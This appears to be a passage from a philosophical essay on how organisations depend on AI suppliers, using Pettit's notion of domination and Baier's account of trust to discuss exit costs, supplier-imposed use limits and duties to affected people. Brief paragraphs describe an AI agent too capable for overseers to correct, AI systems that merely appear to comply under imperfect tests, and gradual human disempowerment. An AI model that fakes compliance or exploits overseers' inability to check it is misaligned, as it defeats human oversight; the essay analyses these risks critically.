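Premise 1 follows a definition from Pettit (1996). *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) uses it to criticise social media companies, whose users have little power over the algorithms that influence them.

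The conclusion doesn't follow from premise 3 alone, because the supplier must also be able to act at will and with impunity. An electricity company could black out a hospital, but the law restricts when it may cut customers off. Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree that depends partly on how difficult or dangerous it would be for the stronger party to interfere. A legally enforceable notice period reduces a supplier's power, as does a substitute the customer can switch to in a morning. An organisation can therefore answer the argument without leaving, by limiting what the supplier may do or by making exit easy.

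Some trust-building leaves the supplier's power over the organisation intact. An audit showing that a supplier has always behaved well doesn't limit that power, as a contract term can. Lowering one's expectations doesn't help either. Pettit repeats Isaiah Berlin's point that a prisoner can't become free by learning to like prison. A council that stops wanting the reports its software can't produce will complain less, but its supplier will have just as much power over it.

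Premise 2 is more doubtful when the weaker party is an organisation. Pettit's ideal is a person who can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. An insurance company has no such dignity to lose, and its dependence on a supplier may be just a commercial risk it chose to take. But a supplier can also have power over people through the organisation. If it can halt a benefits office's payments, it has power over whether claimants can pay their rent, even if they have never heard of the supplier. Maas's *Making Sense of Digital Domination* argues that the liberties people need to function as equals in society increasingly depend on AI systems. The moral objection to dependence is much stronger in such cases than in a dispute between two companies over price.

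### Is it the supplier or the model that dominates?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists in this tradition tend to treat domination as a relation between agents. A flood can stop people from doing what they want, but it doesn't dominate them, and a model that fails at random is more like a flood than an agent that dominates them.

Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that automated decisions can make citizens freer by removing officials' discretion. A claimant no longer has to please an official or worry about the official's mood. But Hamilton points out that Sparks and Jayaram also accept that a bank's lending algorithm might simply transmit the will of the people who made it, so customers need a way to challenge its decisions. Automation may only have moved the discretion from the branch manager to whoever trains and configures the model.

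With today's systems, the supplier or the organisation that runs the model usually has the power. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own server escapes the developer's control, but its patients are still subject to the hospital's decisions about how to use the model.

A model that pursued aims of its own would fit Pettit's account more directly. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that if an AI agent were far more capable than its overseers, the gap in ability would by itself give the agent uncontrolled power. Central banks are also independent, but legislators understand them well enough to change their mandate, and occasionally do. A formal right to override an AI system is of little use if nobody can tell when to use it. Organisations can have a milder version of this problem with ordinary models, such as when engineers accept code that nobody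 has read in full, and a better contract with the supplier would not solve it.

### The case for dependence

The moral philosopher Annette Baier observes in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that nobody can look after everything they care about alone, so people have to let others get close enough to help, and therefore close enough to harm. A defence of depending on AI can start from there and add that specialists do many things better than an organisation could, that each side has a reason to behave well because both lose if the relationship breaks down, and that an organisation that refuses a useful system harms the people it serves. If these premises hold, an organisation may be right to depend even on a system it distrusts.

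Pettit could accept the premise about specialists. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he wants people to be free from subjection to another's will, and he distinguishes this freedom from self-sufficiency.

The premise about mutual restraint is weaker, because the two sides rarely have equal amounts to lose. Suppose a chain of clinics pays £2 million a year to an AI supplier with an income of £4 billion. If the contract ends, the supplier loses 0.05% of its income, while the clinics might lose half their appointments for a month. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a mathematical study of humans and AI, concludes that being needed protects people only if nobody can undercut them. The clinics are in a similar position, because the supplier needs customers but can replace this one. The clinics would have to act with 199 similar chains to put a tenth of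 the supplier's income at risk.

The same study finds that people might halt an AI because they expect it to gain too much bargaining power later, even though both sides would do better if the AI could credibly promise to treat them well. A customer that fears hold-up may turn down a useful system for the same reason. Enforceable limits on price rises can therefore benefit the supplier too, by attracting customers who would otherwise stay away.

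Mutual dependence also has to be maintained. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI systems that rely on people to restore them after failures. If people preferentially restore the systems that treat them well, natural selection can favour good behaviour, but people have to keep restoring selectively. Very heavy penalties combined with imperfect tests can instead favour systems that only appear to comply. These results concern evolving AI populations, so they apply to buying software only by analogy. By that analogy, a customer that renews its contract regardless of how the system behaves has stopped rewarding good behaviour.

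The strongest part of the defence is that refusing can cause harm. Suppose an imaging model finds 40 treatable cancers a year that a hospital's radiologists would miss. If the hospital drops it because the supplier might one day abuse its position, 40 patients a year will have treatable cancers missed for the sake of the hospital's independence. Pettit himself allows that non-domination may not be the only value that matters. But the hospital should compare the model with the best substitute. If another product would find 35 of the 40, switching would mean missing five cancers a year, plus any missed during the changeover. The hospital also needs evidence that the model is beneficial. NHS England lacked such evidence for Palantir's platform when the government decided to keep it.

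A large benefit to patients could justify the clinics staying with the supplier. But that benefit would not show that the supplier has any reason to treat the clinics well, so they would still need some other protection.

### When every organisation has a good reason to stay

Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people to do the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could weaken both kinds of influence without any sudden takeover. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes and its clerks' cooperation has to keep them fairly content. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI did the clerks' work, citizens could still vote, but they could no longer bring the government to a halt by refusing to cooperate.

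The process begins with competition, because a company that keeps people in jobs AI does more cheaply loses business to one that doesn't. As work moves to AI, people lose income and bargaining power, and losing influence in one area makes it harder for them to defend their interests in another. For example, companies that need few workers could lobby for laws that make it easier to replace the rest. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this, and that the result could be a permanent loss of human influence or even extinction.

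Competitive pressure to use AI could start well before AI can do whole jobs. *Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. An accountant who avoids AI out of distrust may therefore lose clients to one who uses it, even if no AI could run the practice alone.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In that scenario, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although new technologies have often provoked conflict that changed their course. Jedlička expects anticipation of advanced AI alone to cause social upheaval, perhaps before the technology arrives.

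Opposition of this kind already exists, for example among NHS patients who opt out of sharing their data. But opposing a supplier doesn't necessarily reduce dependence on AI. When the Pentagon stopped using Claude, it moved the work to other companies' models. Opponents also need something to withhold, such as their labour, and the scenario is about how they might lose that power. Jedlička's best answer is that people may act while they still have it. The scenario leaves out this possibility, which is a real gap, but people who acted early wouldn't necessarily succeed.

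Other critics say that people without jobs could live on shares in AI companies or on the taxes those companies pay. A follow-up essay, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, responds to common objections like this. It uses "shell game" to mean the habit of explaining why one institution will keep serving people by pointing to another. Taxes on AI companies would support people only if the government were still accountable to them, and the scenario gives reasons to doubt that it would be. The essay also discusses the hope that future AI systems will solve the problem, though anyone relying on that hope would be accepting more dependence on AI as a way to escape it.

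Some critics accept part of the argument. For example, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* agrees that culture has always had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, and that AI could remove this constraint. Others think power is more likely to pass to a small group of people than to leave humans altogether.

The final stages of the scenario are speculative, but ordinary economics is enough to show that sensible individual decisions can make exit harder for everyone. Suppose each of ten insurers could spend £500,000 a year to keep a second AI supplier in use. An insurer that pays gains £300,000 from lower prices and quicker recovery. Each of the other nine gains £50,000, because the second supplier stays in business and people who know its product remain available to hire. The total gain of £750,000 exceeds the cost, but the insurer that pays would lose £200,000, so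 an insurer that considers only its own accounts doesn't pay.

If all ten paid, each would be £250,000 better off than if none did. But any one of them would gain £450,000 by letting the other nine pay and spending nothing itself. An industry can therefore end up with a single supplier that none of its members wanted to rely on. Kulveit and colleagues see a similar difficulty with limits on AI, which reduce its value somewhat and work poorly unless they are widely adopted. European banking law reduces the problem by requiring nearly every bank to prepare for exit.

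### Can anyone trust an AI system?

Baier wrote that "we can still rely where we no longer trust." People may have to go on buying from the local shop after someone has poisoned food there, relying on the security guards and on the owner's wish to make a profit. In her account, trust is reliance on another's good will, and someone who breaks it lets the other person down or even betrays them. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed if he overslept, but he would not have let them down. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticises later philosophers for mostly ignoring the difference between letting someone down and betraying them. A supplier lets a customer down if it carelessly forgets to mention a fault, and betrays the customer if it hides the fault to keep the contract.

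If a model has no good will, an organisation can rely on it but can't trust it in Baier's sense. This affects who is responsible when the model fails. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, argue that trust in AI is really trust in the people behind it, and that calling a system "trustworthy" can obscure what those people owe others. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy that understands people through their relationships, and want developers to involve affected communities from the start and record whom they consulted.

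Distrust can be a legitimate response to injustice. A patient whose community has suffered discrimination from a hospital may reasonably distrust it even if its new AI model is accurate. Better test results won't repair that relationship, but they are still relevant to whether the model would help the patient.

Organisations can seem to trust AI agents because they let the agents decide how to do a job. Baier thought that this kind of discretion was central to trust. She describes a husband who leaves the children's care to his wife and then concludes that only fear of punishment keeps her doing as he wishes. If he has any sense, she writes, he will reduce her discretion to almost nothing. Containment limits an AI system's discretion in the same way. The insurer's redesigned workflow lets the model fill in a form but not change a record or make a payment. An agent that is useful because it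 works unsupervised is much harder to contain, so an organisation that distrusts it has to give up some of that usefulness or accept the risk.

Baier also proposes that a relationship of trust is morally bad to the extent that either side relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew of that reliance. She had people in mind, but her test works for suppliers too. A supplier can rely on customers liking its product, since they can know this and still happily stay, but if it relies on their not noticing how hard it has become to leave, those who notice will start looking for a way out.

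### May a supplier restrict lawful uses?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raised the question of whether a supplier may forbid lawful uses of its AI system, which applies to any customer that depends on one. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. But he argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public, and that a company embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". He thinks a company that wants the contract must accept every lawful use.

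The accountability argument has merit because voters can remove a president but not a software company's chief executive. But a lawful act can still be wrong, particularly when the technology is newer than the law. The people whom a government watches or attacks also have no say in the contract. And if a company is free to refuse to sell its product, it is hard to see why it should not be free to sell it for some purposes and openly exclude others. The customer can then decide whether the limited product is worth having.

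The answer depends largely on when the customer learns that the supplier restricts how the system can be used. Suppose a court uses an AI model to interpret for people who don't speak the local language, and the supplier objects to its use in deportation hearings. If the supplier says so before the sale, the court can choose another product. If the supplier says so with a day's notice, after the court has let its human interpreters go, the hearings will stop, and some of the people the supplier hoped to protect may spend longer in detention.

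On Pettit's account, a supplier gains little power to interfere at will from a fixed limit that the customer accepted in advance, but much more from a right to add new limits at any time. A fair rule would let suppliers set whatever limits they like at the start but require long notice of new ones, except where continuing would involve the supplier in serious and immediate harm. Suppliers could abuse this exception, so an independent arbitrator would need to be able to review its use quickly.

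A dependent customer isn't always the weaker party. The Pentagon relied on Claude, but it could threaten to compel Anthropic to supply the model. A rule that protects customers from sudden restrictions should therefore also protect suppliers from punishment for limits they announced openly.

### What organisations owe to people who cannot leave

A benefits claimant can't take their claim to another ministry, and a patient in an ambulance doesn't choose the hospital's software. The organisation controls these people's access to the service, though it may see itself as a customer with little power over its supplier. Amugongo and colleagues observe that many AI systems operate where users have little choice, voice or recourse, and cite the criticism that this places moral demands on the vulnerable instead of requiring commitments from the powerful.

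At a minimum, the organisation should tell people when a model plays an important part in a decision about them, and let them appeal to someone who can change it. The appeal has to work in practice. A benefits officer who handles 60 appeals in a seven-hour day, and sees only the model's score and a short summary, has seven minutes for each case and hardly any basis for disagreeing with the model. The office could test its appeals by slipping in some cases that it knows the model got wrong and counting how many the officers correct. If they correct 5 out of 50, the right of appeal gives claimants very little protection.

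Staff may also be unable to leave. A nurse with a mortgage in a town with one hospital can resign, but doesn't have much choice. Managers who require staff to use a system should give them enough time to check its answers and a safe way to report its mistakes. They should not blame a nurse for missing an error that the workload made almost impossible to catch.

The organisation should also count harm to these people when it decides whether to keep the system, because L in the decision model can leave that harm out. Suppose a wrong refusal costs a benefits office £200 to correct and the claimant £3,000 in debt and missed rent. An office that counts only its own £200 will tolerate 16 times as many mistakes as one that counts the full £3,200.

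People affected by an organisation's AI system don't always benefit when the organisation stops using it. Patients, for example, have no say in whether a hospital adopts or drops a system, and may be worse off if it drops a useful one on principle. So the organisation owes them a decision based on their interests, which may mean keeping a system it distrusts.

### A duty to preserve exit

An organisation can act on such a decision only if it is still able to leave. This suggests a duty that applies even while it trusts the system:

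1. An organisation that makes serious decisions about people who can't leave must be able to stop using a system that harms them.
2. It can't do so if the exit cost has grown so high that stopping would harm them more.
3. The exit cost depends largely on the organisation's own earlier choices.
4. It should therefore keep the exit cost low enough that it could leave.

The example of the ten insurers adds a reason to put such a duty into law.

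The strongest objection to keeping a fallback is its cost. Suppose a hospital spends £1 million a year on a fallback for its diagnostic system, including a second product and regular practice for staff. That money could instead pay for 20 nurses at £50,000 each. If there is a 2% chance each year that the hospital will have to stop using the system, and the fallback would then prevent £30 million worth of harm, its expected benefit is £600,000 a year. If the nurses did at least £1 million worth of good a year, patients would be better off with them than with the fallback.

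This rules out any duty that demands the same preparation from everyone, but it is a less convincing reason for a particular hospital to do nothing. In the example, the fallback is worth its cost once the yearly chance of leaving passes about 3.3%, and nobody can estimate that chance accurately enough to tell 2% from 4%. A hospital that would rather spend the money elsewhere will be tempted to choose the lower figure.

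Sharing a fallback can reduce its cost. If five hospitals of the same size split a £1.5 million fallback, each pays £300,000, and the fallback is worth having even if the chance of needing it in a given year is only 1%. This works if one hospital has a problem with its own installation, but the fallback would be overwhelmed if all five had to switch at once, as in the example of the ten banks.

Some preparations are also cheap enough to expect of almost any organisation. It can keep its own copies of its records and instructions, know where it uses the model and refuse contracts that prevent it from leaving. The expensive preparations, such as keeping a second model in constant use and having staff regularly practise without AI, make sense mainly where people can't leave and a wrong decision could seriously harm them. If a public hospital has to pay for these from its existing budget, its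 patients get worse care in other areas, so a government that requires them should fund them.

Sometimes a hospital can find no adequate substitute that it can afford. Demanding an exit plan would then be pointless, since the hospital probably could not carry it out. The hospital can still contain the system, tell patients and its regulator that it cannot replace the system, and check regularly whether that has changed.
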